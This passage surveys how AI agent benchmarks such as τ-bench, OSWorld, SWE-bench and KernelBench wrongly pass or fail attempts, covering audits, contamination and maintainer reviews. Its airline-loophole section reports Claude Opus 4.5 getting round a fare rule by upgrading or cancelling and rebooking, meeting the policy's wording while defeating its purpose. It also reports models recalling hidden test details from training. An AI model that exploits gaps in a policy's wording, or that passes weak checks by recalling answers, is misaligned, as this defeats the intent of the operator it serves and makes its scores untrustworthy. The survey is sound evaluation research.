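*Trivial targets.* In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks required no change to the environment, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%. Only 6% of the shop tasks required no change. This baseline affects how other agents' scores should be interpreted. For example, if an agent passes 60 out of 100 such airline tasks, including all 38 that require no change, it has succeeded on only 22 of the 62 that do require one, or 35%.

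Zhang and colleagues tested the scoring of τ²-bench more systematically. For each of 146 airline and banking tasks, they ran the reference solution, an empty run, two equivalent solutions, and a set of near-misses, in which the agent skips a required step or gets one argument slightly wrong. The grader judged every run correctly on 89 tasks. On 33 others, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, and it caught an average of only 53% of the near-misses there. The remaining 24 tasks, all from the airline set, had a reference solution that changes nothing, and the empty run got full marks on 23. The banking tasks were added to the benchmark only in 2026, so the weakness seems to have persisted through several rounds of repairs.

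Comparing the possible repairs helps to show whether the do-nothing agent exposed a bad task or a bad grader. Designers could keep the grader and change the task, for example by requiring the agent to log the reason for a refusal, so that a correct refusal alters the database. Or they could keep the task and have the grader check that the agent told the customer no. τ²-bench already has a model judge for this, which assesses plain-language statements about the conversation, but Zhang and colleagues found that no task counts its assessment towards the score. The second repair seems to address the fault more directly. An airline would not consider a customer served if the agent never answered, so this is mainly a failure of outcome validity.

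### Good results that fail

Im's human readers found more false fails than false passes when they checked τ²-bench's database comparison. False fails arise when a target is out of date or too narrow.

Many of OSWorld's browser tasks ran on live websites, and the grader used a page's HTML code to find the relevant part. By 2025, changes to the sites' layout, addresses and functions had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent on the benchmark, by 28 percentage points.

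Its narrow targets were unrelated to the web. One instruction asked the agent to join two spreadsheet files but did not say what to do with the second header row. Another asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs, and the designers had not considered whether an agent would apply it to the blank line between them. XLANG Lab also found tasks that the designers had marked as infeasible, expecting a refusal, but that agents completed with a software extension the designers had not thought of.

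Some grading errors remained after OSWorld was repaired. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models labelled every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on. Of 57 failures from the repaired OSWorld, 8 were false fails and 2 came from broken tasks, one of which asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery. WorkArena's database queries produced no wrong verdicts in 24 failures. This is encouraging for checks on structured records, but the sample is small. If one in ten of WorkArena's recorded failures were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain none about 8% of the time. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it gives no estimate of false passes.

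Designers can test whether a target state is too narrow by running alternative solutions they already know. When Zhang and colleagues tried equivalent solutions on τ²-bench, it rejected none of them. But they had derived these solutions mechanically from the reference solution, and such a test is unlikely to find a method the designers hadn't thought of.

### The airline loophole

On τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the cabin of a basic economy passenger. Anthropic describes this in its guide as a better solution for the user, but acknowledges in the model's system card that it followed the letter of the policy while reaching an outcome the policy was meant to prevent. Anthropic also reports that the model used another loophole by cancelling the reservation and booking a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

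Whether the failing grade was right depends on whether the agent had to follow the policy's text or the airline's purpose. The text allows both steps, so by that standard the target left out an acceptable end state and the grade was a false fail. Judged by the airline's purpose, refusal was the only right outcome, but the task did not state that purpose, just as some Terminal-Bench tasks did not state where to save a script. The benefit to the passenger does not show that the grade was wrong, since the agent works for the airline, and airlines may have rules their customers dislike.

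The exact end state also matters. A passenger who pays for the upgrade and keeps it has the kind of ticket the airline lets people change. The system card mentions an optional last step in which the model moves the passenger back down to basic economy. The passenger would then have a basic economy ticket for different flights, which is what the rule forbids, so a failing grade would be much easier to defend.

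Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loopholes once the policy said explicitly that it was meant to rule out any way of making a change. With that sentence, refusal is the only acceptable end state on either standard. Without it, the plain upgrade is better counted as a false fail in a test of ability. The attempt still shows how the model treats the spirit of an instruction when its wording leaves a gap, although the benchmark was not scoring that.

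### Repairs and their effect on scores

Anthropic wrote a corrected version of the airline tasks, which dealt with the loopholes and with other faults in the set-up and grading. Its models' scores changed as follows:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

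Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored equally on the original tasks but ten points apart on the corrected ones. Opus 4.1 went from seven points behind Sonnet 4.5 to level with it. Anthropic made these corrections itself and tested them on its own models, which is a reason for caution, but an audit at Amazon by Cuadron and colleagues broadly supports the result. It found that errors in the original τ-bench data capped any agent's score at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and about 92% on the shop tasks, and that the errors had carried over into τ²-bench. Such a cap would hold two models of different ability to similar scores.

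Some of the faults were in the target states and some in the requests. Cuadron and colleagues judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions to be underspecified. In the shop tasks, for example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having several on file. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks, part of a public leaderboard of agents, lists 24 of the 50 as having known problems. The leaderboard also offers a Princeton HAL subset of the other 26. An agent that follows the airline's policy fails some of the excluded tasks because their expected end state breaks that policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the rules protect from cancellation.

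Sierra, where Yao and colleagues built the benchmark, released τ³-bench in March 2026. It adopts many of Amazon's corrections and several of Anthropic's. The original code is still available, though marked as outdated, so a score described only as "τ-bench airline" could refer to any of several sets of tasks and targets.

OSWorld's repair was larger. XLANG Lab had spent more than 400 hours checking the benchmark before its release in 2024, but still needed about ten people for two months to deal with some 300 reported problems. Where possible, the team changed the grader rather than the task. It replaced checks on a page's HTML with checks on its URL, accepted several reference solutions where one was too few, and made the grader ignore differences such as a dollar sign in a currency column. It then re-ran the agents, and XLANG Lab asks users on its *OSWorld* page to compare new results only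 with the re-run ones. A difference between a score from before July 2025 and a later one therefore reflects both improvement in agents and changes to the benchmark.

Later gains are easier to interpret. The best agent at the relaunch scored 60.76%, compared with an estimated 72% for people. By August 2026 the leading score was 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the official results. An agent at that level fails about one task in ten, so a few broken or overly strict tasks could account for a large share of its failures.

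The original WebArena benchmark checked the text of the answer, the final address in the browser and the state of the website. Its successor, ServiceNow's WebArena Verified, has audited tasks and reference answers, fixed versions of the data and deterministic graders, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). For tasks that change a site, it instead inspects the requests that the browser sent. *Environment Maps* (2026) reports that this caught false passes that older task-by-task graders had missed.

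However, a browser request is evidence of how an agent acted, and an agent can change a website without using a browser in the usual way. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested an agent that does not produce the expected requests. It kept the corrected task wordings from WebArena Verified, but for tasks that had originally been graded by checks on answers and website state, it returned to those checks because they work for any agent that gets the result.

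### Frozen copies and live websites

Zhu and colleagues advise designers to freeze the environment when they release a benchmark. OSWorld's Chrome tasks support this advice, as does AssistantBench, whose questions are about the open web. Dong and colleagues examined 23 failures on AssistantBench and attributed 5 of them to tasks broken by search engine errors and CAPTCHAs.

Frozen sites also need upkeep. Evaluators have to reset WebArena's sites before testing each new agent, or the previous agent's orders may still be in the shop. *Web$hell* (2026) evaluated agents on 789 of WebArena Verified's 812 tasks because the other 23 needed a Wikipedia archive that could no longer be downloaded. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) uses ten purpose-built websites with fixed starting data, so the same actions always produce the same state and the same verdict. Two runs of one agent may still differ because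 of the model's own randomness.

For tasks that change something, the stronger argument for using a copy of a website is access to the underlying data. An evaluator who hosts a shop can query its database for the order. On someone else's shop, the evaluator can see only the confirmation page, and each test would place a real order. WorkArena gets around this by using developer accounts on a commercial platform, which let the grader query the underlying records, but few websites offer anything similar.

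Testing agents on copies of websites is less realistic. Agents in real use encounter redesigned pages and robot checks, and a high score on a copy is weak evidence of how well they handle them. When the task is to find current information, a frozen copy of the web also leaves part of the relevant ability untested. Dong and colleagues recommend dating both the tasks and the reference answers in such cases. XLANG Lab kept many live sites in OSWorld, replaced some heavily protected ones with equivalents, and marked the tasks most likely to change, though it would build more simulated pages if it were starting again.

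Evaluators who use live sites can at least keep grader failures out of the score. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, raises an error when its grader fails instead of recording a zero. If OSWorld's scripts had stopped with an error when they could not find an expected page element, its maintainers might have learned about many of the 13 broken tasks from their logs before those tasks lowered anyone's score.

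## Checking code by running tests

When an agent writes or repairs software, evaluators can grade it by running tests, short programs that call the code with chosen inputs and check the results. Comparing the changed files with a reference solution would fail most correct repairs, because programmers can fix the same fault in many ways. In principle, tests leave the agent free to write the code in any way, but in the most widely used coding benchmarks, many tests check details that are not in the agent's instructions, and many others miss faults that a user would notice.

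### How SWE-bench grades a repair

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 public Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task began as an issue, in which someone reported a fault or asked for a feature. A developer later resolved it with a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code and its tests. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the pull request, and produces a patch, which is a set of edits to that code. The developer's patch is the reference solution.

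The grader applies the agent's patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the developer's patch is applied, so they are meant to show whether the agent resolved the issue. The pass-to-pass tests, also called regression tests, pass before and after the developer's patch. If one fails, the agent has broken something that used to work. The agent passes the task only if every test in both sets passes.

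Some of the original tasks were unfair or impossible. In 2024 the AI company OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. A later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, which often require changes to several files. It adds a human-written list of requirements to each issue.

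### One developer's tests as a standard for everyone

A developer who writes tests for a pull request wants to confirm that one particular patch works. They know what they named the new function and which error message they chose, and they have no reason to check whether a different solution would pass. The benchmark's basic check confirms only that the original code fails the tests and the developer's patch passes them, which gives little indication of whether any other patch would pass.

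Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, frame the missing requirement as whether every correct fix would pass the tests if it were written by competent developers who work in the repository and have read the task, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes four flaws that it found in benchmark tasks:

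- *Overly strict tests* enforce details of the implementation that the prompt does not specify.
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out requirements that the tests check and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- *Misleading prompts* point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

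Low coverage causes false passes, while the other three flaws mostly cause false fails. An earlier audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), called tests with the first two flaws "narrow" and "wide" and gave an example of each.

Pylint-4551 is an example of a strict test. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes a program that draws diagrams of a codebase. The issue asked for these diagrams to show type hints, so that a parameter declared as text would appear as "a : String". The developer's patch did part of this work in a new function called `get_annotation`. The test file imports that function by name, but the name does not appear in the issue. An agent that draws the right diagrams with a function called something else will fail, because Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file.

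In the task sympy-18199, the tests cover more work than the prompt describes. The function `nthroot_mod` in SymPy, a mathematics library, finds the solutions of xⁿ ≡ a (mod p), meaning the values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out, as in the issue's example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. The pull request fixed this and two other issues with the same function, and its tests cover all three. The agent receives only the issue about the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

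The benchmark's designers could fix either task by changing the prompt or the tests. They could put the name `get_annotation` in the prompt, or test the finished diagram instead. For SymPy, they could describe all three issues or drop the tests for two of them.

Tests that contradict correct behavior are harder to excuse as a matter of scope. *swe bench pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. The developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the tests predate the fix. They therefore require the operator to return "false" when a value is missing from a list, so an agent that implements it correctly fails.

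Some tests of implementation details are fair. An agent might rename an existing method and update the visible tests to match, leaving code that works but fails the original tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the group runs the benchmark, says that for this reason the group instructs models in the prompt not to modify the tests. In a real project, other people's code may depend on the old name, so preserving it is part of doing the job well. This doesn't apply to the name of a new function, because no existing code depends on it.

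### What OpenAI's audits counted

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported.

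Reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Of all 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that were too strict, 18.8% had tests that checked functions the prompt did not describe, and 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. Tasks with unfair tests are far more likely to be in that group than sound tasks. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full 500, but the benchmark's error rate would be higher if any of the 362 unaudited tasks were also flawed. The audit was also unlikely to find many tasks with low-coverage tests, since models tend to pass them.

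If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible to solve and the rest were fair, a perfect agent would score 83.6%, less than three percentage points above the best score at the time. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

OpenAI later audited that benchmark too. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter read the prompts, tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each of these several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This pipeline identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each task, forming their own view before seeing the pipeline's analysis, and their review identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated from the two results that about 30% of the tasks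 were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

These percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4%. They could be too low because the closer reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged. The two reviews also differed on how common weak tests were. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the pipeline chose it in 4.1%.

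Aggarwal and Hu screened every task in SWE-bench Verified and the public SWE-Bench Pro for tests that go beyond the prompt. Two language models from different companies read each prompt and its tests, and a task counted as overspecified only if both models flagged it. The pair flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in the public SWE-Bench Pro. In a trial on tasks with known labels, the pair caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. However, the sound tasks were clear cases that nearly all leading agents solve, so the pair may make more errors on borderline tasks.

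Agents can sometimes solve a flagged task, for example by happening to choose the same error message as the developer. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others. Flagged tasks also tended to be harder, but the gap was more than 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty.

The companies Scale AI and Reflection AI have since repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Not all of these 480 tasks had unfair tests. The largest group, 247 tasks, had problems in the grading software or its environment, and many of the repairs only stopped the grader from running irrelevant tests that could exhaust its memory or time. Another 141 had tests for something the instructions did not mention.

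They required repaired instructions to state any behaviour that the developer's patch added and a hidden test checked, without saying how to implement it. If a test checked the way the developer happened to write the patch, they discarded the task, because stating that requirement would give away the solution.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%. It failed about four tasks, so the grader wrongly failed it on at most that many, but the score does not show how many of its passing solutions were wrong.

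### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench's tests also pass many incorrect patches. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for these by having a language model write additional tests for each task. They ran the new tests on the developer's patch and on the agents' patches that had passed the original tests, and two of the researchers reviewed any task where the results differed.

One case comes from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. The original test used data with values missing from both. An agent built by IBM wrote code that removed the missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the two then differed in length. This code passed the original test but failed a new one in which only x had missing values.

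Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and in 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the original benchmark. On the 26 Verified tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong.

They also found errors in how the grader read the results, which shows that a grader that runs code can make the same extraction errors as a format check. The grader used regular expressions to extract each test's name and result from a text log, and it often misread entries that ran over two lines. In one task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Such errors affected the test lists of 271 Verified tasks and caused the grader to accept more wrong patches.

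Across both benchmarks, the new tests and the corrected log reader exposed 345 wrong patches. Correcting the scores changed 24.4% of the rankings on the Verified leaderboard and 40.9% on the Lite leaderboard. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three, so they tied at 53.6%.

These corrections were small because the new tests found few of the errors. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed in the pull request, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that another file tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran all the developers' existing test files on patches from three agents, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed now failed.

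Wang and colleagues generated tests to expose differences in behaviour between the agents' passing patches and the developer's patch, and found a difference in 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, since the issue may allow both behaviours. They inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently and judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect, which raised the agents' scores by around 6 percentage points.

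*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a more aggressive method, in which models wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. This produced a higher figure: the strengthened tests rejected almost a fifth of the patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

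| Method of finding wrong patches | Patches tested | Share of passing patches judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests generated by UTBoost | 11,041 from 30 agents | 1.0% |
| All of the developers' test files | From three agents | 7.8% |
| Tests for differences, with human inspection | From three agents | About 11% (estimate) |
| Tests generated by SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% |

The first and last methods examined the same patches, so the difference between 1.0% and 19.8% comes entirely from the tests. The higher figure may include some patches that a reasonable reviewer would accept. For example, one task was to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The developer's patch converts the password to text first, because the other program accepts only text. Yu and colleagues added a test with a password that is not text, such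 as a number, and counted the 25 patches that failed it as wrong. A developer who assumed that passwords are always text might call the test too strict.

### KernelBench and the limits of random inputs

Some benchmarks generate test inputs at random, a method called fuzz testing or fuzzing. KernelBench uses it to grade GPU kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on graphics processors. The grader runs the agent's kernel and a reference program on the same random numbers and compares the outputs. If the reference returns f and the kernel returns g, the kernel passes when

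|f − g| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01·|f|

for every number in the output.

*KernelBench* (2025) used five sets of random inputs and supported this choice with a trial of 100 kernels, in which five sets and 100 sets gave the same verdicts. But the trial showed only that the verdicts were repeatable. All the inputs came from the same source, so even 100 sets would miss a fault that this source could never reveal.

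Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench's tests varied the numbers in the inputs but not the inputs' shapes or memory layout, so a kernel could pass even if it worked for only one shape. They re-examined a published collection of generated kernels and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points.

Even for a fixed shape, the input values may be too uniform. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Checker* that KernelBench draws its standard inputs from between 0 and 1. A common operation called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a kernel that omits it returns the same output on these inputs. The grader's error tolerance hides other faults. One task applies softmax to lists of 393,216 numbers, turning each list into positive shares that add up to 1. The average share is about 0.0000025, but the grader allows errors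 of 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes.

To measure how much the official check misses, Du and colleagues planted faults in correct kernels and kept the 7,384 that they could expose with a valid input. The check missed 16.9% of these. It caught most arithmetic faults but missed 78.6% of numerical precision faults.

### When the model has already seen the patch

SWE-bench's issues, patches and tests are public, and so are the projects they come from. Models may have seen all of them in training, a problem called contamination. Remembering a solution can raise a score on any benchmark. When a test is so strict that it requires an arbitrary name, an agent can't work out that name by reasoning about the code, but it may remember it from training.

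OpenAI noticed this when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests use an `edit_only` parameter that the prompt doesn't require. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

For a task with strict tests, the grader's sensitivity is the probability that a correct fix also meets the unstated requirement. Seeing the developer's patch raises this probability, so models that have seen it score higher on these tasks than equally able models that haven't. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, about as much as the best score rose in the six months before the audit. Memory of the patches could produce a difference that large, but the comparison doesn't show that memory produced the gain.

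To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks word for word. Given only the identifier of one task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details word for word, including the exact line numbers of the fix. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model had memorized.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for other models. Human experts revealed each issue a little at a time and watched for information the model could not have got from the prompt. Every model recalled something specific about more than 65% of the tasks, and parts of the patch or tests for more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases where the model named the affected files, which a capable model might sometimes guess.

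Chen and colleagues also disguised the repositories by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting parts of it without changing its behavior. The models' scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same disguises did not lower scores on tasks newer than the models, which suggests that the disguises hadn't simply made the work harder. However, they tested mostly small models, and the drop reflects familiarity with the whole codebase as well as memory of particular fixes.

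The trend over time is less clear. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) removed tasks whose patches had probably been in a model's training data. For medium-difficulty tasks, this lowered the success rates of the top ten submissions by more than 20% in relative terms. But the effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that newer models generalise better. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because a model that can solve most tasks without having memorised them may gain little from memorisation on average but still need it for the few dozen tasks that require an unstated name.

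Some developers screen for memorised solutions. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic excluded problems with signs of memorisation from its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7. *SWE Atlas*, itself a coding benchmark, compared agents' successful patches with the original ones and found too little similarity for word-for-word copying, but it acknowledges that this doesn't rule out memorisation. Such a comparison would probably miss cases like `edit_only`, where an agent can remember one name and write the rest of the patch itself.

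### What better tests can and cannot show

*Coverage*, the share of the code that runs during testing, can reveal untested code, but high coverage doesn't show that the tests check the right things. Django's original password test ran the relevant line, but 25 patches that Yu and colleagues consider wrong still passed. In their experiments, a first round of generated tests exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks. Adding tests to increase coverage raised this number to 198, and adding tests aimed at deliberately faulty patches raised it to 251.

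Coverage is also limited to the code that someone measures. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django task in which the developer's test checks the output of a function called `escape()`. The full fix also required a change to `urlize()`, which processes links and relies on that output. A patch that leaves `urlize()` unchanged passes every original test.

*Generated tests* can explore behaviour that the developer never thought to check, but the right answer for each new input usually comes from the developer's patch, so the tests may copy the patch's arbitrary choices. SWE-ABS inspected its tests by hand and had to correct those for 53 of the 500 tasks because they were tied to details of the developer's patch. UTBoost can add tests only to tasks that at least one agent has passed.

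*Fuzzing* can test a program on far more inputs than a person would write, but it can show only that the program works on those inputs. No general procedure can establish that two programs behave identically on every input. The choice of inputs therefore matters more than their number. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) uses both ordinary sizes and awkward ones such as 1, 3 and 1,025. Without the awkward sizes, its tests found none of the faults that depend on an input's shape.

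Harsher test inputs can also cause a grader to reject correct programs. In *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026), the most aggressive inputs caught 99% of faults in buggy kernels but also led the grader to reject 94% of correct kernels, because the inputs included infinite and undefined values that the grader handled badly. Du and colleagues got better results by choosing inputs for the faults they exposed. With two inputs per task, they detected 94.8% of the planted faults that they had not used to choose the inputs. A test suite that catches planted faults may still miss other kinds of fault.

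None of these methods corrects tests that are too strict, and strictness is harder to prove than weakness. A single wrong patch that passes shows that a test is too weak, but a patch that fails may be wrong, so someone must establish that it is correct before concluding that the test is too strict.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. AI reviewers could call a test too strict only if they produced an alternative fix and ran the tests to show that it failed. They did this for 1,091 tasks, and models from two companies agreed on 963 of them. Running the tests proves that the fix fails them, but the claim that the fix is correct still depends on the models' judgement.

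Aggarwal and Hu instead had a model loosen the tests they had flagged. One Django issue was about a date field that crashed when someone entered a very large year. The original test required the repaired field to return exactly "0-0-0", although the issue did not specify a return value. Across the flagged tasks, 61% of the 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests passed the loosened ones. Counting these patches as correct would raise the scores of the top 30 submissions by up to 12 points, but some of them may be wrong, because loosened tests can also let bad patches through. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

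On the same benchmark, the stricter tests from SWE-ABS lowered the scores of 30 leading agents by an average of 14.6 points. The two corrections are similar in size and opposite in direction, but they would not cancel out for every agent. An agent that guesses developers' choices well but overlooks unusual inputs would lose from both. Even a patch that passes fair and thorough tests may not be acceptable to the project's maintainers.

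## Passing the check versus doing work people can use

One task in METR's *Research Update* (2025) came from stdlib, a large JavaScript library. The agent had to write a function that slices text by the characters a reader sees, so that a family emoji counts as one. The human author's 26 tests check what the function returns for inputs such as empty text, emoji and Chinese. None checks whether the agent documented the function, followed the library's formatting rules or wrote its own tests. The library's maintainers, who decide which changes go into it, expect all three.

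These tests check whether the slicing function works, and it does, so a patch that passes them without documentation is not a false pass in the narrow sense. No further test of the function's output would reveal that the documentation is missing. By contrast, the seaborn patch that crashed on missing data failed to do what the issue asked for, and a better test caught it.

A grader can apply its criterion correctly on every attempt, but if the criterion covers only part of what the user needs, it is a mistake to read the pass rate as the share of work an agent can finish.

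### A first comparison

METR gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from stdlib and one other mature project. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed all of the human-written tests in 38% (±19 points) of its runs. METR's researchers then read 15 of its patches, each for a different task, and judged whether the project could merge each one into its main code without substantial extra work.

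None of the 15 was ready to merge. Four had passed the tests, but all four came with inadequate tests of their own. Of these four, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one got the core functionality wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of the four, about a third of the time the original work took.

Four patches are very few, and the reviewers were not maintainers of the projects. They also knew that an AI had written the code.

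### Maintainers review the patches

In March 2026 METR published a larger study that addressed most of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR did not tell them who had written each patch, although they might sometimes have guessed from the style.

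The main analysis used only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and assumed the maintainers would reject every patch that failed them. METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because the agents hadn't been told to write any. This favoured the agents. In the 2025 comparison, 14 of the 15 patches lacked adequate tests.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers that the same projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. This adjustment assumes that maintainers accept 68% of the patches that should be accepted (a sensitivity of 0.68) and none that should be rejected.

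The adjustment is rough because the 68% is based on 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and from that uncertainty alone the agent's adjusted score could be between 42% and 62%. If some maintainers recognised patches that their project had merged, the 68% is too high and the adjusted scores are too low.

After the adjustment, the agents scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the benchmark's tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

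Strictness about small details does not seem to explain the gap. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every patch at that level as a success, the agents still scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests.

Some of the rejected patches were false passes in the narrow sense, meaning that they did not resolve the issue or that they broke other code. Others worked, but the maintainers found them verbose or out of line with the project's standards. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also flagged more of its passing patches for faulty core functionality. With Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet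 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models. Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that about 11% of passing patches are incorrect, which suggests that false passes account for a minority of the rejections, but they studied different agents.

### What the study cannot settle

METR also estimated that scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly under maintainer review than under the tests, with a standard error of 5.5. METR rightly calls this evidence weak. When the analysis includes only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the difference is in the opposite direction.

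Critics have drawn opposite conclusions from the same five models. Some see no rise in merge rates after early 2025 and infer that coding ability stalled. Others reply that three of the five are mid-sized Sonnet models rather than the companies' strongest, and that the study ends just before the release of models that many programmers found noticeably better. Five data points are too few to distinguish a slow rise from a single step. The second group is right that the result is weak evidence about current agents.

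Another objection is that METR's agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas maintainers often send back a human contributor's first version too, and the contributor then revises it. OpenAI similarly notes that developers wrote the original issues and pull requests for collaboration, often with long exchanges between contributor and maintainer. METR accepts the limitation and does not claim that the agents were incapable of passing review. It expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The objection is a good reason not to read the study as a measure of ability. It does not justify reading a 60% pass rate as 60% of issues resolved, because that reading also assumes there is no second round.

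The review was artificial in other ways. The maintainers could not run the automated checks that a project normally applies to each change. The issues were old, all the patches came from one scaffold, and the three projects may have stricter standards than most software projects.

### Few unfair tests in one sample, many in another

METR counts every test failure as a rejection, which assumes that the tests rarely fail a good patch. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found overly strict tests in more than a third of the tasks it examined.

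The samples explain much of the difference. OpenAI examined only tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are common. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check in three projects, and METR says it did not choose them at random. One issue in 27 is also compatible with a true share as high as about 19%, which is above both the 16% of the full benchmark that OpenAI found flawed for any reason and Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

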